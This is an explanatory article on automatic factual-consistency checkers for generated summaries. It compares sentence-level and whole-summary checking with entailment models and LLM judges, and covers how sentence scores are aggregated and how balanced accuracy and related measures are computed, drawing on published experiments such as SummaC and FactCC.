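# Checking Generated Text for Factual Errors Sentence by Sentence or as a Whole

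## What sentence-level and summary-level checking mean

Automatic factual-consistency checkers compare generated text, most often a summary, with the document it came from and flag anything the document does not support. A checker can judge a summary one sentence at a time (sentence-level checking) or give the whole summary a single verdict in one pass (summary-level checking). The two methods can disagree about the same text.

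*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a four-sentence article about Mars, available in the paper's code repository. In the article, scientists are looking for landing sites, and one candidate, Arcadia Planitia, has odd, sinuous features that could be signs of glaciers. The article supports the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary, which cover the strange shapes and the possible glaciers, but not the third, "This makes Arcadia Planitia ideal for future missions". An entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text supports another, gave a probability of 0.91 that the whole article supported the whole summary. Laban and colleagues also ran the model on every pairing of one article sentence with one summary sentence. The third summary sentence scored no higher than 0.04 with any article sentence, while the other two each scored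 at least 0.98 with one or more.

The 0.91 is a spurious entailment, meaning a verdict of "supported" for a statement that the source does not support. The pairwise run split both the summary and the article, so we can't tell from this example alone which split exposed the error, or conclude that checkers should work sentence by sentence.

### Factual consistency and truth

The sentence about future missions may well be true, but that doesn't matter for a factual-consistency checker. A text is factually consistent if its source supports everything in it, so a true statement that is absent from the source is still inconsistent. In *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries by large language models (LLMs), "water is odorless" counts as an error if the passage contains the claim that water has a smell, even though it is common knowledge. The summary doesn't have to use the source's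 words. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, accepts a sentence if the document states or implies it.

Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary and one machine summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but nowhere in the article. Maynez and colleagues accepted such background knowledge where it is accurate and improves the summary. They also found that over 90% of the material that summarizers added from outside the source was wrong. Laban and colleagues relied on that finding when they put true and false additions under a single "inconsistent" label. This shortcut was reasonable for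 the summarizers of 2020, but it becomes less so as models gain factual knowledge. Even in the 2020 study, the summarizers that started from pretrained language models had the highest share of additions that were true.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Summary checkers give the model source text as the premise and summary text as the hypothesis, and usually use the entailment probability as the score.

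Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* that these models are generally not well calibrated, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that the summary has a 91% chance of being consistent. Developers also train the models mostly on pairs of single sentences and build them for inputs of limited length. In their "full document" condition, Glover and colleagues capped the premise at 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a longer article never reached the model.

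The other kind of checker is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a text. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) describes an early one, which received the article and the whole summary and judged whether they were consistent. Answers such as "mostly consistent" counted as "inconsistent". *ReFEree* (2026), a method for checking summaries of computer code, instead splits the summary into sentences, has an LLM test each sentence against four criteria, and averages the results. A three-sentence summary that fails one criterion in one sentence therefore scores 11 out of 12, or about 0.92.

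Besides entailment models and LLM judges, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) lists metrics that measure similarity between texts and metrics that generate questions from the summary. But most of the evidence on checking sentences versus whole summaries concerns entailment models and LLM judges.

### Three choices behind the word "granularity"

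Researchers use "granularity" for three separate choices.

- The *checked unit* is the piece of generated text that gets one verdict. It can be the whole summary, a sentence, or an atomic claim (a short statement of a single fact, extracted from a longer sentence).
- The *source context* is the part of the source that the checker receives along with that unit. It can be the whole document, a passage of several sentences (a chunk), or one sentence.
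- The *scoring level* is the level at which researchers compare the checker's output with human labels. It need not match the checked unit.

An invented example shows how each can move while the other two stay put. Take this news item as the source:

> The Harwick library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take four months. During that time, people can borrow books from a van in the market square on Tuesdays.

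And take this as the summary:

> The Harwick library will close in March for roof repairs. The library should reopen in July. Until then a van will lend books every day.

The last summary sentence is wrong, because the van comes only on Tuesdays.

Sentence-level and summary-level checking differ in the checked unit, which is the text the judge evaluates at one time. An LLM judge that receives the full news item and the full summary returns one verdict. If it receives the full news item with each of the three summary sentences in turn, it returns three verdicts, which a rule must then combine into one (a step called aggregation). In both cases, the source context is the whole news item and the human label for the summary is "inconsistent".

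Checking the same sentence about July can give different results depending on how much of the source the checker receives. No single source sentence supports it, since the closing date is in one sentence and the four months are in another. A checker that receives one source sentence at a time is therefore likely to raise a false alarm, flagging text that is consistent with the source. If it receives the first two source sentences together, the inference is easy.

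The same verdicts can score differently at the sentence level and the summary level. Suppose only the third sentence of a three-sentence summary contains an error, and a checker flags only the first. Scored by sentence, the checker is right on one of three, with a false alarm on the first sentence and a missed error (an inconsistent text that it passes as consistent) on the third. Scored on the summary as a whole, it is right, because it flagged something and the summary does contain an error, even though it flagged the wrong sentence.

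Published set-ups combine these choices in different ways:

| Set-up | Checked unit | Source context | Scoring level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* | whole summary | whole article | summary |
| Laban and colleagues, main method | sentence | one sentence at a time | summary |
| Glover and colleagues, best average result | sentence | whole article, up to the cap | summary |
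| Tang and colleagues, LLM judges | sentence | whole dialogue | sentence and summary |

The last row can mislead because Tang and colleagues print "summary-level" accuracies for specialised metrics and LLM judges in the same columns, although the two received different inputs. The specialised metrics received whole summaries, though some, including SummaC, then split the text internally. The LLM judges received single sentences, and Tang and colleagues derived the summary verdicts from those. The LLM figures in those columns are therefore evidence about sentence-level checking, despite the heading. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) similarly runs MiniCheck, a small model for checking short statements, on individual sentences and compares the average score with labels for whole summaries. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) isolates the source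 context more cleanly. It keeps the summary sentence as the checked unit and adds more and more neighbouring sentences around the source sentence that a search step retrieves.

### How researchers score a checker

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because datasets differ so much in how many errors they contain. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of consistent summaries runs from 6.6% to 90.6%. A useless checker that passes everything would have 90.6% accuracy on one dataset and 6.6% on another. Laban and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent texts and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

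$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here *TP* is the number of consistent texts that the checker passes, and *FN* is the number that it flags (false alarms). *TN* is the number of inconsistent texts that it flags, and *FP* is the number that it passes (missed errors). A checker that guesses at random or passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%. If a checker passes 81 of 90 consistent summaries and flags 5 of 10 inconsistent ones, its plain accuracy is 86% and its balanced accuracy is 70%. The lower figure better reflects that it missed half of the inconsistent summaries.

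Balanced accuracy needs yes-or-no verdicts, so a checker that outputs scores needs a threshold to convert them. *WeCheck* (2022) points out that ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids having to choose one. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting as half.

A metric can rank summaries well and still give poor verdicts, a problem that *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) examines. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) reports an example from summaries of long documents. On the DiverSumm dataset, MiniCheck had a ROC-AUC of 88.05% but a balanced accuracy of only 55.27% at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Another metric, AlignScore, ranked the summaries slightly worse (84.59%) but reached a balanced accuracy of 74.00%. Presumably 0.5 was a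 bad cut-off for MiniCheck's averaged scores. The two measures are equal for a judge that only answers yes or no, because its verdicts are all there is to rank. GPT-4o, for example, scores 74.88% on both in Zhong and Litman's sentence-level results for the same dataset.

The third common measure is correlation with human scores. It is used when people have graded summaries on a scale or when researchers record the percentage of good sentences. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) uses balanced accuracy for sentences and correlation for summaries. It also adds a system-level test of whether the checker ranks whole summarization systems in the same order as people do.

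The best way to split a text can depend on the measure used. Glover and colleagues tested an entailment model on FRANK, a dataset of news summaries, with single summary sentences as hypotheses. With the whole article as the premise, the model did slightly better than with single article sentences by balanced accuracy (82.0% against 81.3%), but clearly worse by Spearman correlation (0.29 against 0.36). *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark study, recommends ROC-AUC over correlation because it is easier to interpret and act on. Zhong and Litman lean toward correlation for long summaries because of how summaries are labeled.

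### Why sentence and summary accuracies do not compare

Most datasets with yes-or-no labels follow an any-error rule, under which a summary is consistent only if every sentence in it is. Tang and colleagues state this rule explicitly. The same errors therefore affect a larger share of summaries than of sentences. In summaries of the main topics in Tang and colleagues' interview transcripts, annotators found errors in 17.5% of sentences and 37.2% of summaries. For the city council meetings, the figures were 14.4% and 30.4%.

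If each sentence has a chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then a summary of *n* sentences contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For Tang and colleagues' summaries, which average about 2.7 sentences, a *p* of 17.5% gives roughly 40%, close to what the annotators found. Long summaries are much more likely to contain an error. In the part of DiverSumm that Zhong and Litman studied, 320 of 3,143 sentences are wrong, about one in ten. At that rate, a summary of 15 sentences, the average for government reports in the set, would contain an error about 79% of the time.

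Balanced accuracy corrects for the different shares of errors among sentences and summaries, but it does not make the two equally hard to judge. A checker catches a flawed summary if it flags any sentence in it, even the wrong one, which tends to raise the summary score. But it passes a clean summary only if it flags none of the sentences, which tends to lower the score. Both effects seem to be present in Tang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the council meetings. On main topics, its balanced accuracy was 67.5% for sentences and 74.7% for summaries. On marginal topics, which the meetings barely touched, it was 90.3% for sentences and 83.1% for summaries. The summary figures come from the sentence verdicts, so these differences reflect the scoring level and not a change in the checker. A fair comparison of sentence-level and summary-level checking has to score both against the same labels.

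The any-error rule also discards information, because a 15-sentence summary with one error gets the same label as one with ten. Zhong and Litman therefore prefer to label long summaries with the percentage of consistent sentences, unless most sentences in the dataset are inconsistent. Datasets also differ in how their labels are derived. When Laban and colleagues standardised their datasets, they counted a FRANK summary as consistent if a majority of annotators found no error in it, but for SummEval they required the top score from every annotator.

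Summary labels built up from sentence labels can also miss errors that span more than one sentence. Tang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark such errors because the task was already complex enough. Two sentences can each be accurate but mislead together, for instance when their order suggests the wrong sequence of events. A summary with only this kind of error would be labeled "consistent", so a comparison of the two ways of checking would count it as a false alarm if a summary-level checker caught the error.

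## How sentence scores are combined, and what the arithmetic implies

Sentence-level checking produces at least one score per summary sentence, but most users want a single answer for the whole summary. Combining the scores introduces further errors, several of which are predictable from basic probability alone.

### The score matrix

For the Mars example, the pairwise entailment scores that Laban and colleagues obtained form a matrix with a row for each article sentence and a column for each summary sentence:

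| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Two steps reduce this to one number. The first gives each summary sentence a single score, and the second combines those scores. SummaC-ZS, the simpler of Laban and colleagues' two methods ("ZS" for zero-shot, because it needs no training of its own), takes the maximum of each column, which gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. It then takes the mean of these scores, 0.67, whereas the minimum would be 0.04. Without the sentence about future missions, the mean would rise to 0.985.

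Taking the maximum down a column assumes that one article sentence is enough to support a summary sentence, and that the highest score in the column is right. The first assumption fails for the library's July reopening, because the evidence is spread across two sentences. Taking the minimum across the summary matches the any-error rule, but a single wrongly low score gives the whole summary a low score. Taking the mean lets such scoring mistakes cancel out, but it also lets good sentences make up for a bad one.

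Laban and colleagues tried the minimum, mean and maximum at both steps. The maximum followed by the mean did best, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. The maximum followed by the minimum reached 68.8%. Taking the maximum twice did about as well as that (69.1%), even though it gives a summary the score of its best sentence and would give the Mars summary 0.99. The scores may be so noisy that the minimum often comes from a sentence the model has misscored. The choice at the first step mattered more. With the mean instead of the maximum at that step, the best result was 62.8%.

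These gaps are less reliable than they appear. Laban and colleagues confirmed to Glover and colleagues that they had tuned the thresholds for the published SummaC-ZS results on the test data. The order of mean and minimum also reversed with a different entailment model, which Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained on five datasets. Their paper, *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, compared the mean ("soft" aggregation) with the minimum ("hard" aggregation) on the same benchmark. In the version that rechecks each summary sentence against its most relevant source sentences, the minimum scored 73.5% and the mean 73.3%, and the minimum was ahead on four of the six datasets.

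The choice of scores in the matrix can matter more than either rule for combining them. Laban and colleagues' paper describes the score as the entailment probability, but their public code subtracts the contradiction probability from it by default. When Glover and colleagues dropped the subtraction and kept the maximum and the mean, balanced accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.1%.

### A learned rule

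Laban and colleagues' second method, SummaC-Conv, replaces each column's maximum with a histogram, which counts how many of the column's scores fall in each bin. With five bins of width 0.2, the first column of the Mars matrix becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The second column becomes [3, 0, 0, 0, 1] and the third [4, 0, 0, 0, 0]. A small convolutional layer, with one learned weight per bin, turns each histogram into a score for that summary sentence. The method then averages those scores, as the first method does.

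The working version has 50 bins, and Laban and colleagues trained it on 10,000 synthetic examples. It reached 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS, and did better on five of the six datasets. They credit the gain to using the full distribution, since a maximum depends on one extreme score that may be an outlier. That is plausible, but Glover and colleagues got a higher result, 75.1%, from a plain maximum and mean.

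A histogram also cannot always distinguish real support from a stray high score. In the second column of the Mars matrix, one article sentence gives real support and the other three give none. A stray score of 0.99 for an unsupported sentence would produce the same counts, so no set of weights could separate the two cases.

### Dilution

If nine sentences of a ten-sentence summary score 0.95 and the tenth, which contains an error, scores 0.05, the mean is 0.86. A summary with no errors whose sentences all score 0.85, perhaps because it paraphrases heavily, would rank below it, so no threshold on the mean can flag the first summary and pass the second.

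The error lowers the mean by 0.9/*n* in a summary of *n* sentences, which is 0.30 for three sentences, 0.09 for ten and 0.03 for thirty. Averaging also reduces the noise in the scores, but only by a factor of the square root of *n*. If a judge that answers yes or no is wrong on about 5% of sentences, its mean verdict on ten sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.07, slightly less than the 0.09 drop from one error. For thirty sentences, the standard deviation is about 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 drop.

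Dilution doesn't need a faulty checker, though. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, derive how well the mean of perfect sentence verdicts correlates with labels that follow the any-error rule. If each of *M* sentences is faithful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{M-1}}$$

With 90% of sentences faithful, the correlation is 0.95 for three-sentence summaries and 0.77 for ten-sentence ones. The minimum of the same verdicts would correlate perfectly. So averaging costs little on short news summaries and much more on long ones. (With yes-or-no verdicts there is a way out: a mean with the cut-off set just below 1 is the any-error rule under another name. Graded scores offer no such cut-off.)

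A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root, gives low scores more weight. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses one in HallDetect, a checker that splits a text into atomic claims. HallDetect flags a text when the mean falls below 0.5. Nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05 have a geometric mean of 0.71, so HallDetect would not flag this text on the mean alone. With nine claims at 0.95, the tenth would have to score below about 0.002 to bring the mean under 0.5. HallDetect therefore also flags a text if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it, whatever the other claims score. This rule catches contradictions, but a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts can score slightly above zero and go undetected.

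### Accumulated false alarms

The any-error rule avoids dilution but gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a correct sentence with probability *f*, it wrongly flags a correct summary of *n* sentences with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For *f* = 5% and *n* = 10 this is 40%. The two effects pull in opposite directions as summaries get longer:

| Sentences in the summary | Mean score with one sentence at 0.05 and the rest at 0.95 | Correct summaries flagged under the any-error rule, at 5% per sentence |
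|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 40% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 79% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for a ten-sentence summary, the checker would need a rate of about 0.5% per sentence. A stricter threshold for flagging can achieve that, but the checker will then miss more real errors.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of mistake. If a judge gets each sentence wrong with probability ε, and *k* of *M* sentences are faithful, the judge passes all *M* with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup> ε<sup>*M*−*k*</sup>. With ε at 5%, the judge passes 60% of ten-sentence summaries that contain no error and 3% of those that contain one. Its balanced accuracy on these summaries is therefore about 78%, although it is right about 95% of sentences. The expected mean verdicts for the two groups are 0.95 and 0.86, so taking the minimum separates them far more sharply, despite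 its false alarms.

A summary-level checker makes only one decision, so its false alarms don't build up in this way. It would need a balanced accuracy of 78% to match the sentence-level judge in this example. Splitting the summary makes each question easier, but each extra question adds another chance of error, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect matters more. The 5% figure is not pessimistic. When Zhang and colleagues compared five open-weight LLM judges with manual labels, the most accurate one misjudged about 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

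HallDetect's results fit this pattern. It caught 96% to 100% of inconsistent news summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but roughly four in ten of its flags were false alarms. When the same entailment model was given the whole article and summary, it caught only 52%, and fewer than two in ten of its flags were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to a "dilution effect", in which correct content averages the errors away, but this is a guess about what happens inside the model, because the baseline has no averaging step. They also acknowledge that the comparison changes the checked unit and the source context at the same time.

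### Accumulated false support

Splitting the source creates a risk in the other direction. Suppose that a summary sentence is wrong, and that each source sentence has a 1% chance of getting a high entailment score for it anyway. The maximum needs only one such score. Over 50 source sentences, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The same calculation gives 4% for the four-sentence Mars article and 87% for a document of 200 sentences. Splitting a long source into sentences therefore doesn't remove the effect of its length, because the checker still becomes more likely to pass an error as the source grows, even though it reads only one source sentence at a time. Laban and colleagues turned to splitting because their pilot experiments with whole documents failed at about 50 sentences, a length at which a 1% error rate already makes passing an error much more likely.

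The 1% rate is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on the model and the claim. But the same effect occurs in any checker that keeps the highest of many scores. *FIZZ* (2024) describes one that finds the source sentence with the highest entailment score for each atomic fact, then tries windows of up to three sentences around it and keeps the highest score. The final score is the lowest among the facts. The windows help when evidence spans several sentences, but they can only raise a fact's score, so they also create more chances for false support. HallDetect limits the number of chances by dividing the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which makes at most 31 comparisons per claim however long the document is. At 1% each, the chance of false support would be 27%, if the rate stayed the same as the chunks grew longer.

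Another weakness of the maximum is that it ignores everything except the best match. Schuster and colleagues note that if the model wrongly scores a neutral passage as support, that score can hide a passage that contradicts the claim. To address this, they join the source sentences with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores, then run the model again on the combined passage. On contracts averaging 80 sentences, this second run raised the average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 0.415 to 0.528. Some of that gain may come from the extra context and not from correcting false support. On the shorter news articles of Laban and colleagues' benchmark, the second run did not change the overall result when the final step was the mean.

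False support also gives correct sentences more chances to receive a high score. A longer source can therefore reduce a checker's false alarms while increasing missed errors, and a single accuracy figure may hide this shift.

### When mistakes are not independent

A checker's mistakes tend to cluster. An article full of unfamiliar names may make every sentence of its summary hard to check, and a plausible but false claim may score highly against many source sentences. The false-alarm rate for a ten-sentence summary would fall from 40% to 5% if the alarms always coincided, and rise to 50% if they never did. For false support over 50 source sentences, the corresponding limits are 1% and 50%.

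Even moderate clustering makes a large difference. Suppose a fifth of summaries are hard and have a 21% false-alarm rate per sentence, while the rest have a rate of 1%. The average is still 5%, but the any-error rule now flags 26% of correct ten-sentence summaries instead of 40%. Clustering can affect false support even more. If one false claim in ten has a 10% chance of getting support from each source sentence, and the others have none, the average is again 1%. Over 50 sentences, about 10% of false claims then get through. These mistakes are fewer but more systematic, because the same kind of claim gets through nearly every time.

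When sentence scores are averaged, clustering doesn't change the expected score but makes it noisier, because mistakes in the same direction don't cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses a similar problem in reading tests for language models, where several questions are about one passage. It recommends a standard error that adjusts for how correlated the results within a passage are, from counting the passage as one observation when they are perfectly correlated to counting each question separately when they are uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues likewise resampled whole summaries rather than single sentences to estimate the uncertainty of their judges' error rates.

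Errors in the generated text, like the checker's mistakes, can cluster. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and marked each atomic fact as supported or not. The correlation between these labels was only about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. This gives some support to estimates that treat the errors within a text as independent. But the calculation measures each fact against the error rate of its own biography, so it can't show whether some biographies are much less accurate than others.

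### An error flag or a quality score

The best rule depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who has to decide whether a summary can go out unread needs an error flag, and the minimum or the any-error rule fits that purpose. Someone who compares two summarizers may prefer to know how much of their output has support. FActScore, a metric that *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines, is such a quality score. It splits a text into atomic facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports:

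$$FS(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } y}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

A biography with one false fact in ten scores 0.9. This score is informative as a measure of quality, but it is easy to miss as a warning that the text contains an error. Some checkers weight sentences by their role in the summary's discourse instead of counting them all equally.

If a judge is unreliable enough, the mean of its sentence scores will agree with human labels better than the minimum, even when those labels strictly follow the any-error rule, because stray mistakes affect the minimum more. Zhang and colleagues calculated the error rate at which the mean overtakes the minimum, assuming independent errors. It is 17.5% of sentences for one set of news summaries, but for two other benchmarks the minimum agrees better at any error rate below one half.

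Human labels may not follow the strict rule, however. Zhang and colleagues found that labels for whole summaries often track the mean of LLM judges' sentence verdicts more closely than the minimum. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) describes the opposite, "strike-out scoring", in which raters cut a summary's score drastically for a single mistake. That observation comes from manually inspecting cases where a metric and the raters disagreed strongly, so it is weaker evidence about raters in general. Still, a rule may do well against one set of labels because of how those annotators weighed errors.

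No rule for combining sentence scores can detect an error that lies only in how the facts fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* discusses biographies that mix up two people with the same name, such as Dick Hanley the American football figure and Dick Hanley the swimmer. Each fact can be true of one of them and receive a high score. The mean and the minimum are then both high, even though the paragraph as a whole describes no real person.

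## Experiments that change the unit and keep the entailment model fixed

Whether splitting helps depends on how an entailment model's error rates change with the length of the texts it compares, so the arithmetic of combining scores can't settle the question. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and comparing its results when they divide the same articles and summaries into different units. They ran most of these experiments between 2019 and 2022 on English news articles, which averaged about 22 sentences in the main benchmark. Most of the models could read only about 500 tokens at a time. The results therefore describe how that generation of models handled short news articles, and they may not carry over to LLM judges.

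### Two early failures

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) used entailment models to choose between alternative summaries of the same article. It scored every summary sentence against every article sentence, kept the highest score for each summary sentence, and averaged those scores. SummaC-ZS later used the same rule.

For 107 articles, crowd workers had found both consistent and inconsistent summaries among five candidates. The summarizer's top-ranked summary was inconsistent for 42.1% of these articles. Falke and colleagues took BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from several genres. Choosing summaries by BERT's entailment scores reduced the inconsistent share to 28.0%. An older network, ESIM, reduced it only to 39.3%, and a model that ignores word order raised it to 51.4%. In a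 separate test on 100 articles, ESIM increased the share from 26% to 29%. It replaced 11 inconsistent summaries with consistent ones and did the reverse for 14, a difference that could easily be chance. BERT wasn't available for that test.

Long inputs can't explain these results, because the models compared only single sentences. According to one article sentence, a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five entailment models gave the candidate summary "the home was built for inspection" at least a 96% probability of being supported. Falke and colleagues also collected 373 article sentences, each with one consistent and one inconsistent summary sentence about the same content. The best model scored the inconsistent sentence higher in 32.4% of cases, while crowd workers chose it in 16.1%.

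Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, instead gave BERT the whole article and one summary sentence. They argued that comparing single sentences isn't enough, because a summary sentence can draw on several parts of an article and an article sentence may contain pronouns that need context. But BERT did little better than guessing on their 503 hand-labeled summary sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 51.5% after training on MNLI and 52.1% after training on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia.

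Both F1 scores were below 0.09. Together with the balanced accuracies, they imply that each model caught only about 5% of the inconsistent sentences and passed almost everything else. This estimate assumes that 15% of the sentences were inconsistent, the share that Laban and colleagues give for the dataset. One possible reason for the missed errors is that Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral examples before training, so the training data had no claims that the premise neither supports nor contradicts.

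The same BERT architecture did much better with whole articles after different training. Kryściński and colleagues made about a million examples by taking sentences from news articles and either paraphrasing them or introducing errors, such as a swapped name or number. They trained the model, called FactCC, to compare each sentence with the full article it came from, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. The length of a whole article therefore doesn't prevent a model of this size from detecting errors. But the new training data matched the test in subject matter, type of error and premise length, so the improvement doesn't show which of these mattered.

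### Eight ways to divide an article and its summary

Laban and colleagues attributed the early failures to the use of models trained on pairs of sentences to check whole documents. This could explain the 52% accuracy, but not the results of Falke and colleagues, who had already split both texts into sentences. The weakness of the older entailment models explains those results better. With one of the same older architectures, SummaC-ZS had a balanced accuracy of 56.9%. With a pretrained model of roughly BERT's size, it reached 66.6% using the same training dataset and the same rule.

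Laban and colleagues tested the effect of the units by dividing articles in four ways and summaries in two, then running all eight combinations on their six news datasets. They used one entailment model trained on MNLI and another trained on MNLI and VitaminC. VitaminC is built largely from Wikipedia revisions, and annotators wrote its claims so that one version of a sentence supports the claim and the other contradicts it. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. "Fixed" is the maximum-then-mean rule of SummaC-ZS, and "learned" is the histogram rule of SummaC-Conv, which needs more than one source unit.

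| Source context | Checked unit | MNLI, fixed | MNLI, learned | MNLI+VitaminC, fixed | MNLI+VitaminC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole article | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Whole summary | 59.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Whole summary | 64.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
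| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| One sentence | Whole summary | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| One sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

With the MNLI model, balanced accuracy rises from 56.4% when the whole summary is checked against the whole article to 73.5% when one summary sentence is checked against two article sentences. A small part of this increase comes from the learned rule, since the best result with the fixed rule throughout is 71.2%.

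The Mars example did not show whether splitting the article or the summary exposed the error. Judging by the table, neither seems to be enough alone for the MNLI model. With the fixed rule, splitting only the summary into sentences adds 1.0 point and splitting only the article adds 2.3 points, but splitting both adds 13.9. If only the article is split, a single article sentence has to support the whole summary, which it rarely does. If only the summary is split, the model still receives a long premise, which it handles badly.

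The gap nearly closes for the model that also trained on VitaminC. With the fixed rule, it scores 72.1% on both whole texts and pairs of sentences. Its best result, 73.1%, comes from comparing single summary sentences with the whole article. This is an exception to how Laban and colleagues summarize the table. They write that pairs of sentences, or two article sentences with one summary sentence, do best for all four combinations of model and rule, and they recommend pairs of sentences.

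A one-point difference is weak evidence either way. Each average in the table has a standard error of about one point, by a rough calculation from the test set sizes, mainly because some datasets have few summaries in the rarer class, whether consistent or inconsistent. Polytope's test set, for example, has only about 40 consistent summaries. Since every set-up is tested on the same summaries, the differences between set-ups are probably somewhat more reliable than the averages.

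Changing the checked unit has a more consistent effect. In all 14 of the table's comparisons where only the checked unit changes, checking single summary sentences scores higher than checking the whole summary, by 1.0 to 11.9 points. The gain is smallest, 1.0 point for both models, when the model receives the whole article. That is the purest comparison of sentence-level and summary-level checking, because both have the same, complete source context.

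The MNLI model uses the RoBERTa architecture and the VitaminC model uses ALBERT, so their training data may not be the only reason that they react differently to long premises. Laban and colleagues also report 61.3% in their main results for a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and given whole texts, compared with 56.4% in the table above, and they don't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, splitting both texts adds about 9 points instead of 14.

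Splitting is also slower, because the model runs once for every pair of sentences. On the same hardware, the whole-text MNLI model processed about 6,200 documents a minute, compared with about 435 for the SummaC methods.

### The best unit depends on the entailment model

Glover and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same VitaminC model and two RoBERTa models, one trained on MNLI and the other from the developers of ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. Glover and colleagues also tried an intermediate source context, which they called top-K. The model first scores every article sentence against a summary sentence. The program then joins the *K* highest-scoring article sentences into a new premise, and the model compares the summary sentence with this premise to get the final score.

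These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, on the same six datasets when the score is the entailment probability:

| Source context | Checked unit | VitaminC model | RoBERTa-MNLI | RoBERTa-ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 72.3 | – | – |
| Whole article | Sentence | 76.4 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Top-K sentences | Sentence | 76.1 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| One sentence | Sentence | 75.1 | 74.3 | 72.7 |

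With the VitaminC model, using the whole article as the source context works slightly better than using single article sentences. With RoBERTa-MNLI, it works far worse, at 58.8% against 74.3%. The three models' scores are within 2.4 points of each other with single sentences, but 17.6 points apart with the whole article. Splitting the source was therefore safer for anyone who didn't know how well a model handled long premises, though it wasn't always best.

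The average also hides differences between datasets. With the VitaminC model, checking against the whole article worked better on XSumFaith (69.8% against 65.6%), Polytope, SummEval and FRANK. Checking against single article sentences worked slightly better on CoGenSumm and clearly better on FactCC's dataset (89.9% against 84.6%). A likely reason is that some summaries follow the article more closely than others. XSumFaith consists of very short, freely worded summaries that may combine facts from several places, while Kryściński and colleagues observe that the summarizers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences and short passages. A checker gains little from the rest of the article if one sentence contains the evidence.

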